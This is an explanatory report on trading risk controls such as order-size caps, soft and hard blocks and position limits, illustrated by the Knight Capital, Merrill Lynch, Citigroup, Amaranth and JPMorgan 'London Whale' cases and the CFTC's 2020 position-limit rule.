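Knight lost about 7% of the value of its position, partly because its own orders moved prices. For example, if its buying pushed a share from $20 to $21 and it paid $20.50 on average, it would lose 50 cents a share when the price returned to $20, even with no news about the company. Such effects were probably large. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

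Knight then had to sell the shares quickly, and Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount, according to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues. The day after the incident, Knight Capital (2012) announced that it had closed the whole position at a loss of approximately $440 million before tax. Popper (2012) put the loss at about $10 million a minute. In its third-quarter results, Knight reported a slightly higher final figure of $461.1 million, including related costs. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* attributed $457.6 million of this to the trades themselves.

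The Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging* reported irregular trading in 148 stocks, but the exchange undid trades in only six of them. Almost all of Knight's loss was therefore residual loss that it could not recover.

Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. To survive, the firm raised $400 million from a group of investors that included the broker TD Ameritrade, one of its own customers. The Daily Beast's *How Wall Street Computers Almost Killed Knight Trading* (2012) reported that these investors could buy shares at $1.50 and would end up with 73% of the company. Less than a week earlier, the shares had traded at about $10. Knight said that the incident had not harmed its clients, but it did change the prices other people got that morning, some for the better and some for the worse.

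### What the $2 million limit would have done

Knight's unintended position reached $6.65 billion in 2,700 seconds, growing by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a gate that refused every order that would take the position above $2 million would have started refusing orders after about 0.8 seconds. At the same 7% rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

The gate would not have needed to detect the fault in Power Peg, so it would not have depended on bug-proof trading software, which an expert quoted in Fortune called impossible.

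The calculation assumes an even pace, which the volume figures contradict. Knight's position probably grew much more slowly in the first minute. At a hundredth of the average pace, the position would have taken 81 seconds to reach the $2 million limit, but it would still have stopped there.

The way the gate adds up the position matters more. Knight's $2 million limit was on the gross position, so $1 million of purchases and $1 million of short sales would use it up. If the gate had subtracted short sales from purchases, it would have measured only $350 million at the end, about a twentieth of the gross figure. If the position had grown at an even pace, this net figure would have reached the limit after about 15 seconds, when the gross position would have been $38 million.

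The least realistic assumption is that the gate counts each order before sending it. The 33 Account recorded trades only after they had happened and Knight's systems had failed to match them to a customer's order. A block triggered by that account would have come late, and each second of delay would have added $2.5 million to the position. With a ten-second delay, the position would have reached about $27 million. Knight could have avoided the delay by having the router count child orders against their parent orders, as Power Peg did before it lost its counter.

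Stopping the router would also have interrupted genuine customer orders, and the router handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. The 33 Account held several types of position. If it sometimes passed $2 million in normal business, an automatic stop at that level would have halted the router unnecessarily, so Knight might reasonably have chosen a much higher limit. The table shows the effect of different limits, assuming an even pace, immediate counting and a 7% loss.

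| Enforced limit on the gross position | Time until the limit binds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| None, as happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The losses in the first three rows are probably too high, because a smaller position would have moved prices less. Even the $500 million limit, 250 times the one Knight had written down, would have prevented more than 90% of the loss.

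### Why the reviews missed the gap

Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule's requirements. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, which could not reveal a missing control. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not refuse an order. Early drafts of the list also left out a trading group that produced a large share of Knight's orders.

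The firm also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend disaster rehearsal, and one desk mistakenly kept using that data to generate price quotes when the market opened on Monday, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed how that system worked and added an item to a checklist, but it did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

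In March 2012 the chief executive signed an annual certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying the controls. Correct wording would not have stopped any orders.

### The penalty and the remedies

On 16 October 2013 the SEC censured Knight and ordered it to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the incident had cost the firm. It also found that Knight had broken the short-selling rules, which require a broker to mark short sales and make sure it can borrow the shares. Power Peg's orders had bypassed these legal checks as well as the financial ones.

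The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised brokers to study the order because the SEC had not issued formal guidance on the market access rule, although exchanges had already brought some cases under it. WilmerHale pointed out how far the charges extended into software management. The SEC treated the lack of a second check on new code and the failure to retest old code as breaches of a rule about risk controls.

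The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to examine its order routers, its incident procedures, and how it developed and installed software. The consultant also had to check whether the firm's capital thresholds were linked to the entry of orders "on an automated, pre-trade basis". Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations, or alternatives that the consultant accepted, and could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's written approval.

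## Order-size caps and warnings at Merrill Lynch and Citigroup

Unlike Knight's limit, which was sensible but could not block an order, the order-size caps at the broker Merrill Lynch blocked orders automatically. But Merrill set them so high that an order could crash a share price without reaching them. In 2022, caps on individual orders at Citigroup's London business blocked more than half of a mistaken trade, but the rest was still sent out for sale.

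### Merrill Lynch's caps

Merrill put four hard blocks on its orders to comply with the US market access rule, according to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary on the legal blog SEC Actions. The blocks capped the number of shares in an order, capped its notional value, checked its limit price (the worst price the customer will accept) and checked for duplicates. In the unit that traded for large institutions, most orders faced a value cap of $250 million and a share cap of between 5 million and 25 million.

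Merrill Lynch capped orders in one stock at 5 million shares, though the stock traded only around 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). The cap would have allowed a single order 63 times the daily volume, or about three months of normal trading. FINRA later criticised another firm for setting a cap at five times daily volume.

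The SEC found that Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In these "mini-flash crashes", erroneous orders made a share price plummet, then recover within seconds. Google's shares fell nearly 3% in less than a second, and shares in the software company Qualys fell 99% after Merrill used the wrong algorithm for an order of 381,020 shares.

In another case, a customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day. A Merrill trader mistakenly sent the whole order for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. A size cap has to apply when orders leave for the exchange to distinguish this mistake from correct handling. The customer's order is the same size either way when it arrives, but an order spread over the day leaves in small pieces.

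The worst case the exchanges published details of involved shares of the oil company Anadarko. ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), an announcement from the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, describes how a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares at the market price with less than a minute left in the trading day. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck in Merrill's system, so they entered a second order for 150,000 shares using an aggressive algorithm. The price fell from $90.24 to $0.01 in the last second of trading.

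The first order was about 12% of Anadarko's average daily volume, which many caps would allow, but that is about 47 minutes of average trading and the trader left less than one minute for it. A price check would have been a better defence. The exchanges later cancelled every trade at or below $87.56, about 3% under the starting price of $90.24, so a gate that refused to sell at more than 3% below the starting price would have prevented nearly all the cancelled trades. But a market order has no limit price to check, so the firm has to attach one before sending it. The exchanges found that some of Merrill's desks had also introduced their price checks late.

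Merrill asked the exchanges to cancel erroneous trades more than 200 times between July 2011 and October 2014. Those requests gave it a list of orders that its controls should have stopped. In its periodic reviews, Merrill confirmed that the controls were working as expected but did not consider whether the thresholds were low enough to be effective.

The SEC fined Merrill $12.5 million, its largest penalty under the market access rule at the time, and the exchanges fined it another $3 million. Merrill settled both cases without admitting or denying the findings. After the SEC's investigation began, Merrill cut some caps from 25 million shares to 50,000. It was able to keep trading under the lower caps, so it probably hadn't needed the higher ones.

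### How $58 million became $444 billion

Citigroup's mistake on 2 May 2022 led to fines from two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large financial firms. The main accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

That morning, a client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks share prices worldwide. To offset part of the risk, a Citigroup trader planned to sell about $58 million of European shares. The trader's usual spreadsheet tool for building a basket of shares was unavailable, so they typed the trade directly into the order management system. The system had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units.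 Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system created a sell basket of 349 stocks in 13 countries, worth about $444 billion.

One field on the screen multiplied the number of units by the index price, which should have revealed the mistake. But the price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.

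FIA's guide recommends that automated trading systems check whether incoming market data are reasonable and block orders while someone investigates any problem. Citigroup's screen instead substituted a number for the missing data and let the trade continue.

### What the hard blocks stopped

The FCA traced the basket through Citigroup's systems:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
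| Refused by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for sale over the rest of the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
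| Actually sold | 283, each in part | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks in the order system stopped 56% of the basket by value. They applied to each stock separately and refused any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. In theory, the blocks could have let through 349 orders of $2 billion each, a total of $698 billion, which is more than the whole mistaken basket.

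A cap on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had one from May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm never extended it to the London desk. The FCA found that Citigroup's hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume would also have refused every order if it had applied. The block covered only orders sent directly to exchanges, and these orders went through an algorithm.

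The algorithm limited the damage because it was programmed to sell each stock gradually through the day, in line with normal trading volumes, though nobody had planned this as a safeguard. It sold $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes. During that time, four other controls suspended most of the orders. One of them stopped trading in a stock once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold for this control from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more and reduced the amount sold.

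### 711 warnings on one screen

The order system displayed all its warnings in a single pop-up window of 711 lines. Only 18 were visible at once, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. According to the PRA, 65 lines were for hard blocks and the rest were for soft blocks. The trader could either override the soft warnings or cancel everything, and overrode them without scrolling through the list.

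One soft block did cover the whole basket, with a threshold of $100 million. It triggered correctly but could not calculate the basket's value because price data was missing. It showed a message that the value "cannot be found" instead of a figure, and the PRA notes that this line was at the bottom of the list.

A better-designed first window might not have prevented the mistake. A short second window then asked for final confirmation and correctly showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader had already checked a figure that looked right, and clicked "OK".

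The warnings to other staff failed too. As the orders reached the algorithmic system, it generated 284 alerts in six seconds, each for an order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on them. As European share prices fell, the covering team called other desks and checked the news to find out why. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team e-mailed a warning at 9:31, 20 minutes after the orders had been cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

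The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a risk report showed a large and growing short position instead of the long one they expected. After several attempts, they cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10:30. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

In May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. Without the 30% discount each regulator gave for settling, the fines would have totalled £88.1 million. The FCA started with 15% of the revenue earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its cap on baskets, by the desks that used the order system. It then made reductions for factors such as Citigroup's repairs to its controls and the PRA's penalty. The combined fines were larger than the trading loss, whereas Knight's fine was a small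 fraction of what it lost.

### Choosing the number

A size cap has to be higher than the orders a firm means to send and lower than those that would do serious harm. The best guides for setting it are the firm's past orders and normal trading volume.

The stock that traded 79,000 shares a day averaged about 200 shares a minute, since US exchanges are open for 390 minutes. A cap at 10% of daily volume would be 7,900 shares, or 39 minutes of average trading. If a desk usually orders 500 shares and someone types two extra zeros, the order becomes 50,000 shares and the cap blocks it. With one extra zero, the order becomes 5,000 shares and passes. A cap of 3,000 would catch both mistakes, but it would also block a genuine order for 4,000. Whether the lower cap is worth having depends on how often the desk sends such orders and how much a delay costs it.

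A cap set at a fixed number of shares rarely suits more than one stock. Merrill's revised cap of 50,000 shares would be about 1.5% of a day's trading in Anadarko but 63% in the smaller stock. FIA recommends separate caps for different types of instrument, based on typical activity, with adjustments for each trading venue.

What a cap measures can matter more than how tight it is. After the incident, Citigroup cut its cap on each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million, but a basket of 349 stocks could still reach $87 billion. It also set a $4 billion cap on baskets in London, which was 69 times the size of the intended trade but less than 1% of the mistaken one. Typing a value into a box for units multiplies an order by the price of a unit, here more than 7,000. When a common mistake is that large, a generous cap on the total blocks it without restricting ordinary trades.

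A cap that is too tight can itself cause losses. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to transfer 3,516,027 shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order. Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase but did not see the rejected sale until after the closing auction. They split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, in time for the auction, but the second part was too late. Citigroup had bought more than four-fifths of a normal day's volume with no price limit and no matching sale. The price rose, then fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

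The exchange's cap worked as intended, and the client's order was genuine. The loss came from treating two linked orders as separate, which turned a transaction with almost no exposure into a large purchase. Citigroup later changed its software to check orders against each exchange's limits before sending them and to stay within those limits.

People also tend to loosen limits that get in their way. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in one Citigroup business changed a cap on the value of price quotes about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of these changes raised the cap. The PRA found that the traders didn't know they needed approval.

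### Overlapping checks

No single cap would have stopped all of these mistakes. Article 15 of RTS 6, the European Union's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, requires several controls:

- Price collars refuse orders priced too far from the market.
- Maximum order values cap the money in each order.
- Maximum order volumes cap the number of shares or contracts in each order.
- Message limits cap how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends.
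- Repeated-execution throttles switch off an automated strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on.

Value and volume need separate caps because share prices vary widely. An order for 2 million shares at 10 cents is worth $200,000, so it would pass a $1 million value cap even if that many shares take weeks to trade. An order for 20,000 shares at $500 would pass a cap of 50,000 shares while committing $10 million.

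MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires these controls. The FCA's summary of MiFID II's requirements also includes limits on market and credit risk, restrictions on what each trader may trade, and a way to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. Citigroup had most of these controls in some form. The FCA fined the firm partly for breaking a UK rule that requires thresholds to suit the business.

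FIA's guide recommends that the trader, the broker and the exchange each cap order size. The trader's cap reflects its own tolerance for risk. The broker's is based on its review of what that customer should be able to trade, and the exchange's protects the market from orders larger than it can absorb. FIA warns exchanges not to set their caps too low and asks them to publish the figures so that firms can design their systems around them. Published caps might have helped Citigroup in 2018, if its software had used them.

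Some controls belong in only one place. According to FIA, traders should set the limit on repeated executions because the right number depends on their strategy. Exchanges are best placed to limit messages because they know how many their systems can handle. A message throttle should never block a cancellation, because a firm could then be stuck with orders it is trying to withdraw. FIA advises against making message throttles compulsory, arguing that no single design suits every strategy. FIA represents the firms that would have to pay for the throttles, and the EU required message limits anyway.

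Overlapping checks take time and can look redundant. In January 2021, a Citigroup business asked its technology team to switch off some checks in the software that sends orders to exchanges, because another system had already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the checks on duplicate child orders, volume and price. That May, one client's order led the system to send about 600 orders a second, and it generated 1,066,493 child orders before staff cancelled the client's order. The exchange spotted the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the control that would have sent it was switched off.

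The earlier system had checked a single valid parent order, much as Knight's checks had in 2012. Two checks that look the same on a list may examine different things if they run at different points in an order's path, so a firm should find out which errors each one catches before removing either. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following trades through all of them.

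Checks at the exchanges could not have caught Citigroup's $444 billion basket, because the algorithm sent the exchanges only small slices of the order in each stock, and only Citigroup's own systems had the total.

### When a soft block is worth having

The Citigroup case is strong evidence that a trader under time pressure can dismiss an accurate warning. We can learn little from it about how often warnings work, because a trader who reads one and cancels the order doesn't appear in a regulator's notice. Citigroup could not have known this either. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

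An incident in November 2020 suggests that traders ignore warnings partly because they have learned from experience that the warnings usually mean nothing. A trader on the same type of desk closed a pop-up warning that the system would attach price limits to some orders, and later explained that traders often saw this message because of problems with market data. This time, a software update had applied the limits by mistake, and the orders took far too long to execute, though the loss was minor.

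Soft blocks are useful when large or unusual orders are often genuine and the trader has information the control lacks. For this reason, it makes sense to combine a warning at 30% of daily volume with a hard block at 95%, as Citigroup did for orders sent directly to exchanges. For the stock that trades 79,000 shares a day, an order for 20,000 shares would go through without a warning, one for 40,000 would need confirmation, and one for 80,000 would be blocked.

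The warning also has to be rare, and it should show the figure that reveals the mistake. Citigroup's system generated 711 lines about individual stocks instead of one line comparing the basket's total value with the desk's usual trades. If the system can't calculate the figure, refusing the order is safer than displaying a message that the figure is missing. Someone other than the trader should review the overrides to catch misuse and to find warnings that traders always dismiss, which the firm should fix or remove.

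Both regulators define a hard block as a limit that an individual trader cannot override, which leaves room for a risk manager to approve a large genuine trade. Approval takes longer than clicking through a warning, but a risk manager who did not build the order is more likely to notice that the total is wrong. The same reasoning applies to per-purchase caps on AI agents. If a soft block warns only the agent, the agent that made the mistake decides whether to continue, so the warning needs to reach a person before the money leaves the account.

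## Position limits: Amaranth in 2006, JPMorgan in 2012 and the federal rule of 2020

A trader who buys 100 contracts 20 times a day will own 100,000 after 50 trading days, probably without ever exceeding an order-size cap. A position limit caps the total holding across all the accounts that one party controls.

Like a broker's credit threshold, a position limit applies to a running total. But it is usually a number of shares or contracts instead of a sum of money, and it is often the same for everyone, because it also protects others from a holder large enough to move the price.

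Position limits are common in futures markets. In a natural gas futures contract, one side agrees to sell and the other to buy 10,000 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas in a named month at a set price. If the price rises by one cent per MMBtu, the buyer (who is "long") gains $100 and the seller (who is "short") loses $100. Most traders close their positions before the contract expires by making the opposite trade. Open interest is the number of contracts still outstanding.

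### Amaranth and the two gas exchanges

In 2006 Amaranth Advisors, an $8 billion hedge fund, at times held 100,000 natural gas contracts for a single month, equal to about 5% of the gas the United States uses in a year. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), for which staff analysed millions of trades. Amaranth mostly bought contracts for winter delivery and sold contracts for other months, betting that the gap between their prices (the spread) would widen.

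Amaranth traded natural gas contracts on two exchanges. The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) limited traders to 1,000 contracts in the last three days before a contract expired. For earlier months it had only "accountability levels" of 12,000 contracts, in any one month or in all months combined. A trader could go over an accountability level, but NYMEX could then ask for an explanation and order a reduction. The Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) offered cash-settled gas swaps, which traders used in the same way as NYMEX futures. ICE had no limits because a law from 2000 exempted it from federal oversight.

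Amaranth exceeded the accountability levels almost every month in 2006, and NYMEX repeatedly raised them. NYMEX also gave Amaranth a higher fixed limit of 2,500 contracts near expiry, which the fund broke in February and May. NYMEX sent a warning letter each time. In June, NYMEX's staff calculated that Amaranth held 46% of the open interest in August futures and 79% in futures for March 2008. When the staff also counted options and swaps on NYMEX, the shares fell to 22% and 39%, and the staff took no action.

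On 8 August NYMEX finally told Amaranth to cut its short position in September futures. Amaranth did so partly by moving into October futures, and within two days it held 63% of the open interest in that contract. NYMEX told it to cut that position too. By 11 August Amaranth had cut its September position on NYMEX to about 22,000 contracts, which satisfied the exchange's officials.

They could not see that Amaranth was increasing its positions on ICE at the same time. The table shows how many contracts Amaranth was short.

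| Date | Exchanges counted | September contracts | October contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | NYMEX futures only | 53,979 | 47,995 |
| 10 August | NYMEX futures only | 24,277 | 63,994 |
| 21 August | NYMEX and ICE | 56,423 | 113,451 |
| 29 August | NYMEX and ICE | 104,707 | 90,232 |

In April, Amaranth's head energy trader, Brian Hunter, told another trader that one nice thing about ICE was that it had no expiry limits.

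The September contract expired on 29 August. NYMEX, worried about a late burst of selling, asked Amaranth not to trade heavily in the last half hour, and Amaranth finished trading early in the afternoon. Another hedge fund, Centaurus, kept buying, and the price rose about 60 cents in the final hour. A 60-cent rise costs the holder of 100,000 short contracts $600 million, and Amaranth lost nearly that much on gas that day.

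Amaranth then had to deposit more money, called margin, to cover possible losses. The requirement passed $3 billion by 8 September, leaving the fund no money to buy more gas contracts and support prices. The spread between March and April 2007 gas prices fell from $2.49 on 25 August to 58 cents on 21 September. Amaranth lost more than $2 billion on its gas positions in about three weeks, then sold them and liquidated the rest of its portfolio.

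If the 12,000-contract level had been a hard limit on each month's combined position across both exchanges, the same 60-cent rise would have cost Amaranth at most $72 million on its September contracts.

A limit on the net position across all months would have done much less. At the end of July, Amaranth was short about 182,000 contracts for September, October and April, and long about 169,000 for December, January and March. The net was only 13,000 contracts, barely above NYMEX's level for all months combined. Amaranth's compliance officer told NYMEX in August that the fund was "almost net-flat insofar as risk". But the positions offset each other only if prices for different months move together, and Amaranth was betting that they would not. A trader long 60,000 March contracts and short 60,000 April contracts would have had a net position of zero and lost $1.15 billion as the spread between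 the two prices fell from $2.49 to 58 cents.

### JPMorgan's limits and the new risk model

JPMorgan Chase was Amaranth's clearing firm, so it guaranteed the fund's trades and collected its margin. Its staff had worried about the size of the fund's positions. Six years later, the bank's own traders in London built a position so large that other traders nicknamed the person behind it the "London Whale". *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on nearly 90,000 documents, though the London traders declined to be interviewed.

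The position belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits. It held credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. Buying this protection is a short position, which gains when companies look weaker, and selling it is a long one. JPMorgan described the portfolio as a hedge against losses on its lending. The portfolio's net notional value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. It lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

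The office used five measures of risk, and between 1 January and 30 April 2012 it breached the related limits and advisory levels more than 330 times. One of these limits capped the loss from a tiny rise in the cost of credit protection. The portfolio exceeded it by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Managers received routine reports of the breaches but mostly ignored them or raised the limit.

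This happened with value at risk, which JPMorgan set at the loss it expected to exceed on one day in twenty. The office's limit was $95 million and the whole bank's was $125 million. On 16 January the portfolio pushed both over their limits, and the bank stayed over for four days. On 23 January, risk staff asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, and each replied, "I approve."

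The staff expected a new model to end the breach. An analyst in the Chief Investment Office had written it at the request of a manager who supervised the traders, and it cut the office's measured value at risk from $132 million to $66 million for the same portfolio. JPMorgan put the model into use before its developers had fixed problems that the bank's model reviewers had found.

The new model halved the measured value at risk, so the limit should also have been halved, from $95 million to about $47.5 million, to remain as strict. The portfolio would still have breached the lower limit. Someone at JPMorgan recommended a limit of $70 million, which would have been too loose, but it stayed at $95 million and the traders could keep buying. On 6 April the new model gave a value at risk of $68 million, while the old one gave $192 million, twice the office's limit and well over the limit for the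 entire bank.

Dimon later told Congress that the new model had allowed the traders to take more risk. JPMorgan told the subcommittee that this was not why it changed the model, and a bank may have good reason to replace a model that overstates risk. But the timing casts doubt on JPMorgan's account, and in e-mails about ending the breach, approval of the model was repeatedly presented as the main solution.

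The "comprehensive risk measure", which estimated the loss over a very bad year, gave a clearer warning when it reached $6.3 billion in late February. The office's chief market risk officer told a colleague that the figures looked like "garbage", but the bank's model group disagreed and attributed the latest increase to $33 billion of new positions. The eventual loss was close to the estimate, though this may be partly luck.

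The Chief Investment Office had no position limits. JPMorgan's Investment Bank commonly used concentration limits, which cap how much of one instrument a desk can hold, for the same credit derivatives. A cap on notional value would have needed no model, so a new model could not have relaxed it. If losses were proportional to size, holding the portfolio at its December level of $51 billion would have cut the loss to around $2 billion. This estimate is rough because the mix of positions also changed and a smaller portfolio would have been easier to sell.

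### What the 2020 rule covers

Amaranth's collapse added to pressure for federal limits. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) already limited positions in nine agricultural contracts, and in 2010 Congress told it to set limits for other physical commodities and for equivalent swaps. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, a federal court threw out the CFTC's first attempt, from 2011, and proposals from 2013 and 2016 never became final. The rule the CFTC adopted in October 2020 was its fifth attempt, according to the Futures and Derivatives Law Report's *Derivatives Position Limits* (2021).

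The CFTC's rule, *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), applies to 25 "core" futures contracts and to futures and options linked to them. Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives* divides the 25 core contracts into nine agricultural ones that already had limits and 16 newly covered ones. The 16 cover energy, metals and more farm products, including natural gas, crude oil, gold and coffee.

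The main limit applies in the spot month, when a contract is close to delivery and a trader with enough long contracts can "squeeze" the sellers. If the sellers owe the trader more gas than they can find, they must buy their way out of their contracts at whatever price the trader demands. The CFTC therefore sets the limit at or below 25% of deliverable supply, the amount of the commodity that sellers could reasonably obtain and deliver at the contract's delivery points at normal prices.

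For natural gas, suppose that sellers could deliver 100 million MMBtu at the delivery point during the month. That is 10,000 contracts of 10,000 MMBtu each, so the limit could be at most a quarter of that, or 2,500 contracts. The CFTC's actual limit is 2,000 contracts, which implies a deliverable supply of at least 80 million MMBtu. The exchanges supply these estimates and the CFTC reviews them. The review matters because an exchange earns money from trading, which gives it some reason to prefer a generous estimate.

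Outside the spot month, federal limits apply only to the nine older agricultural contracts. For the other 16, exchanges may choose between fixed limits and accountability levels. This leaves a significant gap if the aim is to prevent another Amaranth, because the fund's largest losses in September came from contracts for delivery the following winter and spring, and the federal rule does not limit gas positions that far ahead.

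The rule does address Amaranth's move to ICE. ICE turned its gas swaps into futures in 2012, so they now count as linked contracts. Privately arranged swaps also count if they are "economically equivalent", meaning that their material terms are identical to those of a covered contract. The CFTC ignores some differences, such as contract size and, for gas swaps, delivery dates less than two days apart. The narrow definition makes it easier for traders to know which swaps count, but it also lets a dealer take a swap outside the limit by changing a material term.

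Natural gas also has looser limits for contracts that settle in cash. The 2,000-contract limit applies to these separately on each exchange. Mondaq's *CFTC Adopts New Position Limits for Physical Commodity Derivatives* lists a further "conditional" limit, under which a trader who holds none of the contracts that require delivery may hold 10,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange that lists them, plus 10,000 equivalent swaps. If three exchanges list them, the total is 40,000. The argument is that a trader with no claim on physical gas cannot squeeze the sellers. Such a trader can still profit by moving the price that determines the cash payments, though, and no single limit caps the trader's total position across exchanges and swaps.

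### Exemptions for hedging

A gas producer that plans to sell 50 million MMBtu can fix the price now by selling 5,000 futures contracts. If the price rises, it loses on the futures and gains on the gas, so counting only its futures would overstate its exposure. The rule exempts such "bona fide hedges", which must reduce a risk from the trader's commercial business.

The CFTC lists common types of hedge, and a trader who uses one can exceed the federal limit without asking the CFTC first. For other types, the trader applies to an exchange, and DLA Piper (2021) notes that the CFTC can review the exchange's decision. Exchanges also set their own limits, and a trader needs a separate exemption to exceed those.

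The 2020 rule ended an older "risk management" exemption, which had let dealers exceed the limits to offset swaps they had sold to investors with no commercial interest in the commodity. Dealers can still exceed the limits to offset a swap with a producer or another genuine hedger, and may rely in good faith on the customer's word that it is one. This is reasonable because a dealer can't inspect a customer's warehouses, but it makes the remaining exemption depend partly on information from a party that benefits from it.

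### Adding accounts together

To stop traders from getting around a limit by opening more accounts, the CFTC requires a person to add up the positions in every account whose trading they control, directly or indirectly, or in which they own 10% or more. People who trade together under an agreement, even an unspoken one, count as one trader. A person must also add together positions they hold in accounts or funds with substantially identical strategies, even where their stake is below 10%.

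Suppose a firm has interests in four funds, all trading spot-month gas futures that require delivery, where the limit is 2,000:

| Fund | Firm's connection | Position | Counts towards the firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Controls trading | 900 long | 900 |
| B | Owns 30% | 800 long | 800 |
| C | Owns 5%, no control | 1,500 long | 0 |
| D | Controls trading | 200 short | −200 |

The firm's total is 1,500 contracts long, including all of fund B's position, even though the firm owns less than a third of the fund. If fund B buys another 600 contracts, it will hold 1,400, which is under the limit, but the firm's total will rise to 2,100 and exceed the limit.

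The firm can leave fund B's position out of its total if the two make their trading decisions independently. Among other conditions, they must not know each other's decisions or share the staff who make them, and the firm must notify the CFTC. The firm's total then falls to 700, and fund B has its own limit of 2,000. The test depends on who makes the trading decisions, so a company that ran several AI trading agents through separate accounts would normally have to add their positions together.

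### Do position limits reduce harm?

The best evidence for limits is how gas prices moved when Amaranth traded and when it stopped. On 31 July 2006, its trading drove the spread between March and April gas up 72 cents. This led to the collapse of MotherRock, a smaller hedge fund that had bet the other way. On the morning of 29 August, the spread between September and October gas rose from about 37 to 50 cents during Amaranth's heaviest buying. After Amaranth stopped, the spread fell about 40 cents in an hour. No news about gas supply explains these moves.

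John Arnold, the head of Centaurus, was considering buying some of Amaranth's positions when the March–April 2007 spread was at $1.15. He wrote in an e-mail that "the only reason it's still $1 is because of your position" and offered 45 to 60 cents. Four days later, after Amaranth had sold, the spread was at 58 cents. Arnold had an interest in talking the price down, but his forecast was accurate.

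People who were not trading against Amaranth also say its trading cost them money. The Municipal Gas Authority of Georgia had to fix the price of half its winter gas before September, and its customers paid $18 million more than they would have at later market prices. This figure probably overstates the harm from Amaranth, because anyone who fixes a price before the market falls pays more than someone who waits, whatever caused the fall.

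Opponents of position limits see Amaranth's collapse differently. Some observers cited by the subcommittee argued that it showed the market working well, since a reckless trader failed without bringing down the market. Giberson, in *Amaranth Autopsy*, took the report's main message to be that the fund had taken chances in 2005 and been lucky. On this view, Amaranth's investors lost money on a bad bet. Large speculators also take the other side of hedgers' trades, so a tight limit could make hedging more expensive for the companies it is meant to protect.

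The price evidence is also incomplete. Gas storage was unusually full in 2006, but traders' memories of the 2005 hurricanes could explain part of the high price of winter gas. The subcommittee acknowledged that it could not tell how much Amaranth's selling had lowered the September price in late August, because the price of physical gas was also falling. The sharp rise on 29 August came after NYMEX had asked one large trader to hold back while another kept buying, so restraining a single trader may have made the rise worse.

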